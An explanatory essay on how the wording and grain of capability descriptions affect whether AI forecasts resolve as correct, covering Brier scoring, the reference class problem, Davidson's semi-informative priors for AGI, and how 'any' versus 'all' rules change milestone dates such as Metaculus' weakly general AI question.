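# How the grain of a capability description decides whether AI forecasts count as correct

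## What has to be settled before a forecast can be called right

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually name an ability and a date by which AI systems will have it. Researchers collect these forecasts in surveys, forecasting websites score them, and officials and investors plan around them. Somebody eventually has to decide whether each forecast came true, and that decision depends partly on what happened and partly on how broadly or narrowly the forecaster described the ability.

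Nobody can judge the hypothetical forecast "AI will be able to translate books by 2027" right or wrong until someone specifies which books, how well, which AI systems, with how much human help, and who judges the result. The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had a chain of AI agents translate the openings of 15 recent novels from French, Polish and Japanese into English, about 8,000 words of each. Fifteen keen readers took part, with two readers per book. They read both the AI version and the published human translation without knowing which was which, and a day later compared the two versions side by side in passages of about 300 words.

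A judge could use the results to mark the forecast right. Readers picked out the AI version in only 17 of 30 comparisons, which is close to chance. They said they would gladly keep reading the AI version 54% of the time, against 66% for the human version. All the automatic scoring programs the team tried rated the AI version higher. If the forecaster meant only that authors could get such a service, the judge could also point to Kindle Translate, which Amazon had already introduced for self-publishing authors.

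Another judge could use the same study to mark the forecast wrong. Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 excerpts, which might be chance, and in 522 of 772 short passages, which is too lopsided to be chance. In a small follow-up with two books in Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, the human version won 103 of 111 passages. A strict judge might refuse to rule, because nobody in the study read an AI translation of a whole book.

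### Grain, resolution criteria and verdict

A *capability description* is the wording a forecaster uses for what an AI system will be able to do. Its *grain* is how specific it is. A coarse description ("translate books") covers many different cases, and a fine one ("translate a French crime novel into English so that most readers take it for human work") covers few. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for which events make the forecast true or false. The *verdict* is the judgement of whether the forecast came true.

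Metaculus is a website where people post probability forecasts and administrators later settle them. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend that authors define their terms, work through edge cases, and then apply Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which asks whether someone who could see the future could say definitively if the criteria had been met. One of the site's examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because it is unclear how to tell one AI goal from another.

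The book forecast fails the test too. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call such a forecast a proto-question, meaning that its general idea is clear but nobody could settle it objectively as written. Even ordinary words can cause this problem. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" A judge could count the company's announcement, its permission to run tests or its first paid ride as the expansion, and these events are months apart. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, and the dispute went to an arbiter, who had to define more precisely what counted as a restaurant and as "regularly" selling something.

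Careful drafting helps, but only up to a point. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues, and forecasts on annulled questions are never judged right or wrong.

The headline also has to match the criteria underneath, because it is the part most people remember. Moderators who use Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* look for headlines that claim more or less than the criteria do. The same problem appears in a well-known survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, conducted in 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in the abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that AI would outperform humans at translating languages by 2024. Later rounds reused the 2016 task questions with minor edits. The closest item in the 2023 round, printed in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and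 colleagues, 2024), describes a much weaker ability, which is translating about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation.

The researchers' forecast is easier to defend under the question wording than under the abstract. Readers of novels still preferred professional translators in 2026, which counts against the abstract's version. But an AI system that wins a third of passages against published literary translators probably beats an untrained bilingual, at least when translating into English.

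### Six dimensions of grain

A description can be coarse in one respect and fine in another. The table compares the translation item with the same survey's definition of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ..."

| Dimension | What someone has to fix | HLMI | Translation item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Which cases the claim covers | Every task | Most types of text, most popular languages |
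| Pass mark | How well the system must do | Better | About as good |
| Conditions and cost | Under what limits of time, money and equipment | More cheaply | Open |
| Population | Which people and which systems count | Human workers; machines in general | Fluent but unskilled bilinguals; anything a top lab could build within a year |
| Autonomy | How much human help is allowed | None ("unaided") | Open |
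| Acceptance by others | Whether anyone has to use, buy or approve of the result | No ("feasibility, not adoption") | No |

The HLMI sentence specifies a lot in a few words. The translation item leaves two gaps, so a system that needs a human editor or costs more than a translator may or may not count. The item's entry under population comes from the survey's definition of a "feasible" task as one that a leading lab could implement in under a year if it chose to. It is reasonable to ask a researcher to estimate this, but it is hard to judge afterwards, because a task can be feasible in this sense even if no existing system does it.

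The same label can cover definitions that differ along these dimensions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give another definition of HLMI from the survey literature: systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This definition has "most" instead of "every" and "at least as well" instead of "better", and it drops the condition on cost. Someone who compares two HLMI dates may therefore be comparing forecasts of different events.

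Acceptance of a capability can lag far behind the capability itself. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products, and both from measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, a contested name for AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Translation has a similar problem. In 28 of the 30 comparisons that Ferstler and colleagues collected, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one. The study can't show whether readers' beliefs about the translator affected their preferences or the reverse. But if beliefs do affect preferences, labelling a translation as AI on its cover could put off some readers even if the text stayed the same.

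### Any and every

The word "books" in the invented forecast has neither "any" nor "every" in front of it, so it could be read either way. Widening the category makes the forecast easier to fulfill under the "any" reading and harder under the "every" reading.

Let C be a category of tasks and D a wider one that contains everything in C and more besides. If AI can do something in C, it can do something in D, because that same task is in D. If AI can do everything in D, it can do everything in C. In probabilities:

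- P(AI can do something in D) ≥ P(AI can do something in C)
- P(AI can do everything in D) ≤ P(AI can do everything in C)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI can do each task by some date, independently of the others. With one task, the chance that AI can do any of the tasks and the chance that it can do every task are both 80%. With ten tasks, AI can almost certainly do at least one, but the chance that it can do all ten is about 11% (0.8^10). Real tasks are not independent, and if AI could do either all of them or none, both chances would stay at 80%. With or without independence, the chance for a single task is never higher than the chance for "any" or lower than the chance for "every".

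A book counts as a success here if readers chose the AI version in more than half of its passages. Across the 15 books, the AI share ranged from 4% to 88%, with the highest share for a novel called *Hooked*. If the category contains only *Hooked*, AI passes under both the "any" and "every" readings. If it contains all 15 books, AI still passes under "any" but fails under "every". If it contains only the book at 4%, AI fails under both, and widening the category to all 15 books changes the "any" result to a pass.

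Coarse descriptions therefore favour neither optimists nor sceptics. An optimist can point to one success inside a broad category, a sceptic can point to one failure inside the same category, and each has read the sentence in a way the English allows. ("Most" follows no such rule. Adding easy cases helps and adding hard ones hurts.)

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting sites' concrete criteria for AGI narrow the target, which probably makes their predicted dates earlier because narrower targets are easier to hit. That seems right for AGI, which requires doing most or all of a very large set of tasks. But for a forecast of the "any" kind, such as AI making some important scientific discovery, narrowing the field to chemistry would make the target harder to hit and the predicted date later.

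### How a verdict becomes a score

Forecasters often give a probability instead of a flat yes or no, and a 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. The usual tool for grading it is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 after a yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 after a no.

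Suppose somebody gave the book forecast 70%, and two judges settled it using only the 2026 study, with the same readers and texts. One judge asks whether readers can spot the AI version, finds that they can't, and counts the forecast as correct, for a squared error of 0.09. The other asks whether readers like the AI version as much as the professional's work, looks at the 772 passages, finds that they don't, and counts the forecast as wrong, for a squared error of 0.49.

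That swing is larger for more confident forecasters, so an unclear description can affect their scores the most. Subtracting one score from the other gives p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p − 1. At 50%, the choice of grain doesn't affect the score, since both verdicts score 0.25. At 70% it changes the score by 0.40, and at 95% it changes it by 0.90.

A change of 0.40 in one forecast's score matters more when the average covers fewer forecasts. Bosse and colleagues tested AI models on 1,499 questions about current events, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.149. One flipped verdict would barely change either average. In a record of 20 forecasts, flipping the verdict on one forecast made at 70% moves the average by 0.02, which is more than the gap between those two models. Records of forecasts about advanced AI seem much closer to this smaller size,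 and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The Brier score is fair in the sense that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If an event's real chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. But this holds only if the forecast is scored on the event the forecaster had in mind. If someone honestly wrote 70% for "readers can't tell" and the judge settles a different question, 70% may not be the forecast with the best expected score.

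### Where grain enters

Grain can change the result at three separate stages, and people who disagree at one of them often think they are disagreeing at another.

The wording of a capability description affects a forecast when the forecaster estimates the probability. To estimate how likely AI book translation is, most people look for comparable past cases (a reference class), and the wording suggests which ones to use, such as earlier predictions about translation software or about machines making art. The wording also determines what the probability refers to. Two forecasters with identical views of the technology may give 90% and 20% if the first is thinking of instruction manuals and the second of poetry.

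The grain of the description matters again when someone judges the forecast. Criteria written in advance bind the judge, which is why Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question is open. People who write criteria afterwards already know what happened and may have a stake in the verdict, as in the cultured-meat bet. The choice of judge alone can decide the verdict, as with the novels, where readers preferred the human translators' work but scoring programs gave the AI higher scores.

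Grain matters a third time when someone combines verdicts into a score. Suppose that by the deadline AI translations satisfy readers in English but in none of four other languages. A forecaster who gave 70% to "at least one of the five" scores 0.09, and one who gave 70% to "all five" scores 0.49. One who made a separate 70% forecast for each language has one hit and four misses, for an average of 0.41. A careful forecaster would not have used the same number for all three, since "at least one" can never be less likely than "all five". But a reader who sees only "70%, AI translates books" cannot tell which was meant.

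## Choosing a reference class for the base rate

The book-translation forecast fits several reference classes, and a class's base rate is how often the outcome occurs within it. If three of ten earlier predictions about translation software had come true on time, the base rate would be 30%. It might be quite different for predictions about machines making art, or about products that a large company has already launched.

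Any single thing or event has a great many properties, so it belongs to a great many classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. John Venn, an English logician, noticed this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers call it the reference class problem.

### Narrow classes and uniform ones

The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, illustrates the problem with a dog called Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, it seems fair to say there is a 5% chance that Flint has them. But Flint is also a dachshund, a small dog and a brown dog, and fleas may be more or less common in each of these groups than among dogs in general. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, so someone with reliable figures for both dogs and dachshunds would use those for dachshunds.

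This works as long as the classes are nested. Suppose 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and nobody has figures for dachshunds, which are both. Neither class is narrower than the other. Reichenbach thought people in this position should withhold judgement until they had more data.

A reference class can also be too narrow. The narrowest class containing Flint has only Flint in it, so the frequency of fleas in that class is either 0 or 1. Only someone who has examined Flint knows which, and that person doesn't need a base rate. So the forecaster has to use a broader class, and under Reichenbach's rule the choice depends on which statistics people happen to have collected. Henry Kyburg refined this rule. Suppose 25% of Californians have a degree, and the figure for southern Californians could be anything from 10% to 40%. The narrower class only makes the estimate vaguer,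 so Kyburg would keep the 25%.

Kyburg also noticed that people can build a class to fit the conclusion they want. For example, the class of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members live to twelve, but it is useless for predicting how long Flint will live. An AI equivalent would be the class of AGI and every technology that arrived ahead of schedule. Nobody would openly propose that class, but "technologies that experts underestimated" is similar, because technologies are included for having arrived early.

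Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter standard than narrowness, which was to use the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. A class is homogeneous if no way of dividing it further changes the frequency of the outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster should pool brown dachshunds with the rest if colour doesn't affect the frequency of fleas, which adds data, but split the class by age if age does. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) points out that nobody can check every possible division with a finite amount of data.

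All of this advice works best for things people can count. The narrowest reference class for the development of AGI contains only that one case, which is still under way.

### Hájek's argument that everyone has the problem

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem isn't limited to frequentists, who define probability as frequency within a class. He found that some versions of each of the other main accounts of probability have a reference class problem of their own.

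The classical account, associated with Laplace, defines a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so someone has to decide which cases are equally possible. In a well-known puzzle from Bas van Fraassen, the answer depends on that choice. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that the next cube has a side under half a metre is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, but 1/8 if every volume is, because a cube with half the side has an eighth of the volume.

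In Rudolf Carnap's logical account, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, as calculated in a formal language. It depends on the evidence and on which properties the language has words for. Propensity theorists say a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. If they mean a tendency under repeatable conditions, they have to specify which conditions must be the same each time. Subjectivists say a probability is a person's degree of belief, and those who want beliefs to match known frequencies have to specify which frequencies.

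Some versions of subjectivism and propensity theory avoid the reference class problem. A subjectivist can allow any beliefs that are consistent with one another, and a propensity theorist can say only that each single event has its own tendency. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anybody should rely on probabilities when deciding what to do. A forecaster who may assign AGI any probability avoids the problem but has no reason to prefer 3% to 60%.

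Hájek then separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what an event's probability *is*, given that different reference classes produce different answers. Hájek's solution is to stop looking for a single number, because a probability always relates an outcome to a condition. The chance that Flint has fleas can be 5% given that Flint is a dog and 8% given that Flint is a dachshund, without any conflict. Textbooks usually derive conditional probabilities from unconditional ones, defining P(A given B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B). Hájek would treat conditional probability as basic instead.

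Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains of which of these conditional probabilities a person should act on. For forecasters, this is the problem that matters. The probability of AGI within ten years may be well defined both given that a scientific field is trying to build it and given that it would transform society, but a government still has to decide how seriously to plan for it.

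The main reply to Hájek is that some rule might still choose among the candidate classes, even if there are many. Thorn complains that people who call the problem fatal typically only describe it, and that Hájek's doubts about inferring probabilities from frequencies rest on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. Better rules might settle cases that Reichenbach left open. For example, Flint belongs to one class in which 60% live to twelve and another in which 40% do. If there are no other relevant figures, Thorn's approach would put Flint's chance between 40% and 60%. Thorn returned to such overlapping classes in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019).

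That proviso is easy to overlook. Roth and Tolbert repeat a puzzle about a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people in the audience paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts in the audience paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% going by the whole audience, 33% going by the Canadians and 10% going by the scouts, so someone following Thorn's approach might settle on a range of 10% to 33%. But nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so one of the payers must be both a scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so the chance that he failed to pay is zero.

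So the reply is somewhat convincing, but mostly where people have counted the members of each reference class and know how the classes overlap, and neither is true for AGI.

### What changes with thousands of predictions

Roth and Tolbert accept that data cannot settle the probability for one individual. Their claim is about large sets of predictions, such as a hospital's estimates of which patients will be readmitted within twelve weeks. Two statistical models could be equally accurate, match the data for every group anyone has thought to check, and still disagree about many patients. The hospital would then have no good reason to follow one over the other. Roth and Tolbert show that the hospital can always resolve such a conflict, because the disagreement helps to locate the error.

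They rely on a procedure called Reconcile, which they published with a colleague in 2023. The hospital finds all the patients for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than some tolerance. It splits these patients by which model predicts the higher number and takes the larger group. Within that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than the tolerance, so at least one must be off from the true readmission rate by more than half the tolerance. The hospital measures the actual rate, corrects the model that was off, and repeats the process.

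Suppose model A predicts 30% for a group of 2,000 patients, model B predicts 10% for the same group, and the actual rate is 12%. Lowering A's predictions by 18 points reduces its Brier score within the group by 0.18², or about 0.03. Brier scores can't go below zero, so the corrections must eventually end, and by then the models give similar predictions for nearly everyone. In Roth and Tolbert's worked example, the models start with Brier scores of at most 0.1 and finish within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. That takes roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 data points.

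The procedure creates new reference classes out of the disagreements, so nobody has to find the right one in advance. But AI milestones fall far short of its conditions. The proof requires independent draws from a single distribution, and groups large enough to measure frequencies in. The historical classes that forecasters use for AGI are tiny by comparison. One discussed below has 11 listed examples and another has two.

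Accepting rougher agreement reduces the number of cases needed, but not to 11. By the same formula, which ignores constant factors, getting two models within 20 points of each other on 80% of questions would take about 265 resolved cases. Forecasting sites might be able to supply that many questions about AI, but the questions would not be independent. One unusually good AI model can settle thirty of them in a week, all in the same direction, and those thirty results may carry little more information than one.

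Questions about test scores would also be the wrong sort for the most important forecasts, such as those about AGI. Several hundred verdicts on test scores could help two forecasters reconcile their views on test scores. But those verdicts are evidence about AGI only if AGI belongs in the same class as test scores, and the procedure can't settle that without some verdicts on AGI itself.

### Base rates for AGI

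Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, carefully tried to estimate a base rate for AGI anyway. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published the report, and Hájek was one of its reviewers. Davidson asks how likely AGI in the coming years should seem to someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who has heard only how much effort went into it each year and that AGI has not arrived.

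Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with a first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of getting AGI in the very first year, and lowers the estimate after each failure. In the version Davidson mainly uses, the chance for the next year after n failed years is:

1 / (1/f + n)

If f is 1/100, the chance is 1 in 100 at the start and 1 in 170 after 70 failed years. The chance of failing in that next year is therefore (1/f − 1 + n) / (1/f + n). When someone multiplies the failure chances for m years in a row, nearly everything cancels, and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

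P(success within m years) = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

At the end of 2026 the field has been going for about 70 years. The table shows the chance of AGI in the next ten, on a definition that no system has yet met. (On a looser definition that AI already meets, there would be nothing left to forecast.)

| First-trial probability | Where it comes from | Chance in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Laplace's rule, with no reference class | 12% |
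| 1/50 | Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, optimistic reading | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020, as an upper limit | 5.6% |
| 1/130 | Developments that transformed work and society, as an upper limit | 4.8% |
| 1/170 | Notable mathematical conjectures | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | Ambitious technologies, conservative reading | 2.6% |
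| 1/3000 | Ambitious technologies, as a lower limit | 0.3% |

Laplace's rule assumes that, before any research begins, every possible success rate is equally likely. For AGI, that implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. Davidson rejects the rule because people already know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

The other rows use some of that knowledge. Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most relevant class, because researchers are trying to build AGI. The 2020 class works as a check, because if fields are working on ten transformative technologies at once and each has a high annual chance of success, the forecaster will expect an implausible number per decade. The limit from past transformations assumes that history contains two developments on that scale, and Davidson says that there may be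 none with an impact comparable to AGI's. Mathematical conjectures have the best data of the four classes and, in Davidson's view, the least relevance. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate.

People who agree on a reference class can still disagree widely about the base rate, because 1/50, 1/300 and 1/3000 all come from the same class. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Taken at face value, the list supports an estimate near the optimistic figure of 1/50. Accounting for the failures it omits lowers the estimate, but the list doesn't show by how much.

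Track records won't settle the choice of reference class soon either. If AGI doesn't arrive in the next ten years, a forecaster who said 7.8% gets a Brier score of 0.006 and one who said 0.3% gets almost exactly zero. The scores will differ noticeably only if AGI arrives in that time, and both will then be poor, at 0.85 and 0.99.

### What counts as one try

The model also requires the forecaster to decide what counts as a trial. Under Laplace's rule, even a trivial change in the length of a trial affects the forecast at first. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 99% with one-month trials, 91% with one-year trials, and 83% with two-year trials. After 70 years of failure, this effect has almost vanished, and all three versions give between 12% and 12.5% for the next ten years.

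For smaller values of f, the risk is that a forecaster forgets to adjust f when changing the unit of time. A forecaster who chooses 1/100 per year and keeps 1/100 when switching to months will raise the ten-year figure from 5.6% to 11.3% without any new evidence. Davidson avoids this by setting the chance of success over a fixed period. If the reference classes suggest a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, the forecaster picks the f that produces that chance for the chosen unit, and the figure for the next ten years is 3.8% with either months or years.

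Defining trials by effort instead of time does change the estimate. Davidson also tries counting a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. The switch would make no difference if AI research grew as fast as research in general, about 4.3% a year. But Davidson estimates that it has grown by about 11% a year, which gives about two and a half times as many trials per year. The switch raises Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, from 4% to 8%. The same adjustment, with growth continuing at 11%, raises the 2.6% in the table to about 5%.

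A third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system as a trial. Computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending much more on it, so this version has many trials between 2020 and 2036, and the central estimate rises to 15%. Part of the rise in the estimate comes from starting the count later, which Davidson thinks makes more sense for computing power.

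The starting date depends on how broadly someone describes the attempt. People have been trying to build AI since 1956, but they have been trying to automate their work for as long as there have been societies. With f at 1/100, counting from 1956 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, and counting from 5000 BC gives 0.22%. Davidson points out that a year of ancient history shouldn't count as much as a modern one, since technology advanced far more slowly then. Weighting each year by technological progress brings the figure back up to 5%, so the much broader description lowers the estimate by less than a factor of two.

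Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. It combines the three kinds of trial and allows some chance that AGI is impossible. Davidson also calculated that the estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had still not arrived by 2025.

Davidson admits that the judgements behind f are too rough to respond to small changes in the definition of AGI. A slightly stricter definition could make the forecast come true years later, or not at all, without changing the base rate. A commenter on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that the same prior should then also fit mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, since they share AGI's reference classes. Davidson's answer would be that each technology needs its own classes and weights. That would help distinguish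 AGI from mind reading, which differs from it in many ways, but not two definitions of AGI that differ by a few words, because they belong to all the same classes.

Another reader, commenting on the explainer *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, went further and denied that a "first trial" at AGI is defined clearly enough to have a probability. Davidson acknowledges that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but argues that the inputs affect the results far more than the form of the model does.

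A bigger limitation is that the person in isolation knows nothing about what AI systems can do, so the model treats 2026 as one more year without AGI, like 1975. This was deliberate, because Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people who would then add evidence about AI systems' abilities.

### Reference class tennis

Forecasters call reasoning from similar past cases the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case at hand the inside view. Some experiments support the outside view. *Inside Outside View*, an online summary of the debate, describes one in which students predicted when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first visualised how, where and when they would do it expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so thinking about the details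 had made the predictions worse.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disputed whether this lesson carries over to AI. In a mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because an outside view needs data that is close to independent and identically distributed. Christmas shopping provides such data because it happens in much the same way every year, but AGI has never happened. Without such data, he argued, people are only drawing analogies, which they tend to choose after deciding on the answer.

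Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition. Hanson even suggested a reference class for events that supposedly have none, consisting of the occasions when somebody predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it.

Yudkowsky asked for roughly the condition that Roth and Tolbert would need twenty years later to prove that two models will end up agreeing. But Hanson is right that a comparison can be informative without a guarantee of agreement. His proposed class is less convincing, because it contains many failed prophecies and also the atomic bomb, and somebody has to decide how many of each to count.

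Yudkowsky calls arguments over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". A sceptic puts AGI in the class of prophecies about a transformed world, nearly all of which failed. An enthusiast puts it in the class of machines that experts had called impossible, such as aeroplanes. AGI belongs to both classes and neither contains the other, so the argument can continue indefinitely. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objected mainly to people who name a class and then treat the discussion as over. Commenters who disagreed with the post made the fair point that people who reject a base rate usually say their own case is exceptional, as investors said about internet companies before the crash.

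The post *Multitudinous outside views* makes the general point that if choosing a reference class takes judgement about which events are similar, then the outside view rests on an inside view. That seems correct, but it is mainly an objection to people who use only one class. Davidson used four, said how relevant each one was, and published the resulting range.

A range like that is useful even to someone who disagrees with it, because it shows how strong the other evidence must be. To reach an even chance of AGI in the next ten years, a forecaster who starts from f = 1/100 needs evidence that is about 17 times as likely to turn up if AGI is coming within the decade as if it isn't. That factor rises to 37 for f = 1/300 and to about 300 for f = 1/3000. Choosing 1/300 over 1/100 therefore changes the evidence needed by a factor of about two, so two people who disagree over that choice would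 probably learn more by discussing what current AI systems can do.

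## Whether a milestone requires all tasks, any task or an average

A *milestone* is a capability, or a set of capabilities, whose arrival date somebody is predicting. A milestone that covers several tasks needs a rule for combining them. It might count as reached when AI can do any one of the tasks, eight out of ten, or all of them, or when its average score is high enough. Two forecasters who agree about every task can still predict dates decades apart if they use different rules.

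### Ten tasks with a median of five years

Take ten tasks that AI can't do yet, each with an even chance of arriving within five years. Assume that they arrive independently, and that a task's chance of arriving in the coming year stays the same for as long as it is outstanding. The arrival times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that AI can do a given task after t years is:

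F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/5)

The chance that none of the ten has arrived is 2^(−t/5) multiplied by itself ten times, or 2^(−2t). This falls to one half after six months, so the median wait for the first task is half a year. The chance that all ten have arrived is F(t)^10. For that to reach one half, each task has to be 93.3% likely to have arrived, which takes 19.5 years. For the rules in between, the chance that at least k tasks have arrived is:

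P(at least k) = Σ C(10, j) × F(t)^j × (1 − F(t))^(10−j), summed from j = k to j = 10

Here C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks out of ten. Setting the sum to one half gives a median of 4.3 years for the fifth task and 9.8 years for the eighth. A forecaster who correctly estimates a median of five years for each task should give the complete list only a 0.1% chance of arriving within five years.

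The last few tasks take so long because fewer remain that AI could master next. The average wait for the next task rises from about nine months when ten are outstanding to just over seven years when only one is. The whole list takes 21 years on average, and the last two tasks account for about half of that.

Real tasks aren't independent, since a better model often improves at many things at once. A simple way to account for this is to split each task's arrival rate equally between work on that task alone and a shared breakthrough that would deliver all outstanding tasks together. Each task still has a five-year median, but the median time until all ten arrive drops to 10 years. If the tasks depended only on the breakthrough, all ten would arrive on the same day and the choice of rule wouldn't matter.

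| Assumption | First task | Fifth | Eighth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks | 0.5 years | 4.3 | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| Half the rate from a shared breakthrough | 0.9 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| All tasks arrive together | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Independent, but one task has a median of 30 years | 0.5 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 33.9 |

(The fifth task arrives later in the second row than in the first because, until the breakthrough comes, the tasks arrive at half speed.)

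One hard task barely affects when the first and fifth tasks are achieved, but it largely determines when all ten are. Without it, the other nine would take 18.8 years. If its median were 60 years instead of 30, the full list would take 60 years instead of 34. People arguing about an "all" milestone are therefore often arguing about its hardest task.

### The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

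Metaculus has hosted a question with an "all" rule since January 2020, when Anthony (2020) posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A single system has to do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
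- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours' worth of play

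The question requires a "single" system that can do every task, which is harder to achieve than having some system for each task. The single system must also be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

In early 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four parts as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the video game. Those are three different models, so the list doesn't show that any one model meets all three parts, although newer models can probably do most of what their predecessors could. Mollick returned to the subject in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert (Blockchain.News, *Weak AGI Criteria Debate*, 2026).

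There is evidence that an AI system has passed a Turing test, but it doesn't quite fit the clause. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test* describes much longer tests in the Loebner finals, where four judges each questioned a bot and a person for 25 minutes a round over four rounds, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver.

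When GPT-4 was new, the post argued that the Turing test is the hardest of the four clauses because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. A machine also gives itself away by knowing too much, or by refusing to discuss chemical weapons, which some forecasters have suggested as an easy way to catch a commercial chatbot. Commenters on *Is weakly general AI already possible* agreed that the Turing test was the main obstacle. One was amused by the idea that a chatbot might fall short only because it couldn't play the video game, which is roughly the situation Mollick described in 2026.

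The organisers last held the Loebner Prize contest in 2019, in a format without judges, and nobody can win the prize any more. Metaculus settled its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "Ambiguous". The weakly general question avoids this problem by requiring only a test "of the type", but somebody still has to decide how closely a modern experiment must match the original. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* gave a 60% chance before the question closed to new predictions.

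The SAT clause has a different problem, which is that outsiders can't check how many SAT exams a model was trained on. Current models can do the mathematics easily, but developers train them on enormous amounts of text, which may well include more than ten of the exams, and rarely publish what was in it. The Winograd clause is less of a worry, though crediting GPT-3 with passing the original challenge doesn't establish a score of 90% on a robust version.

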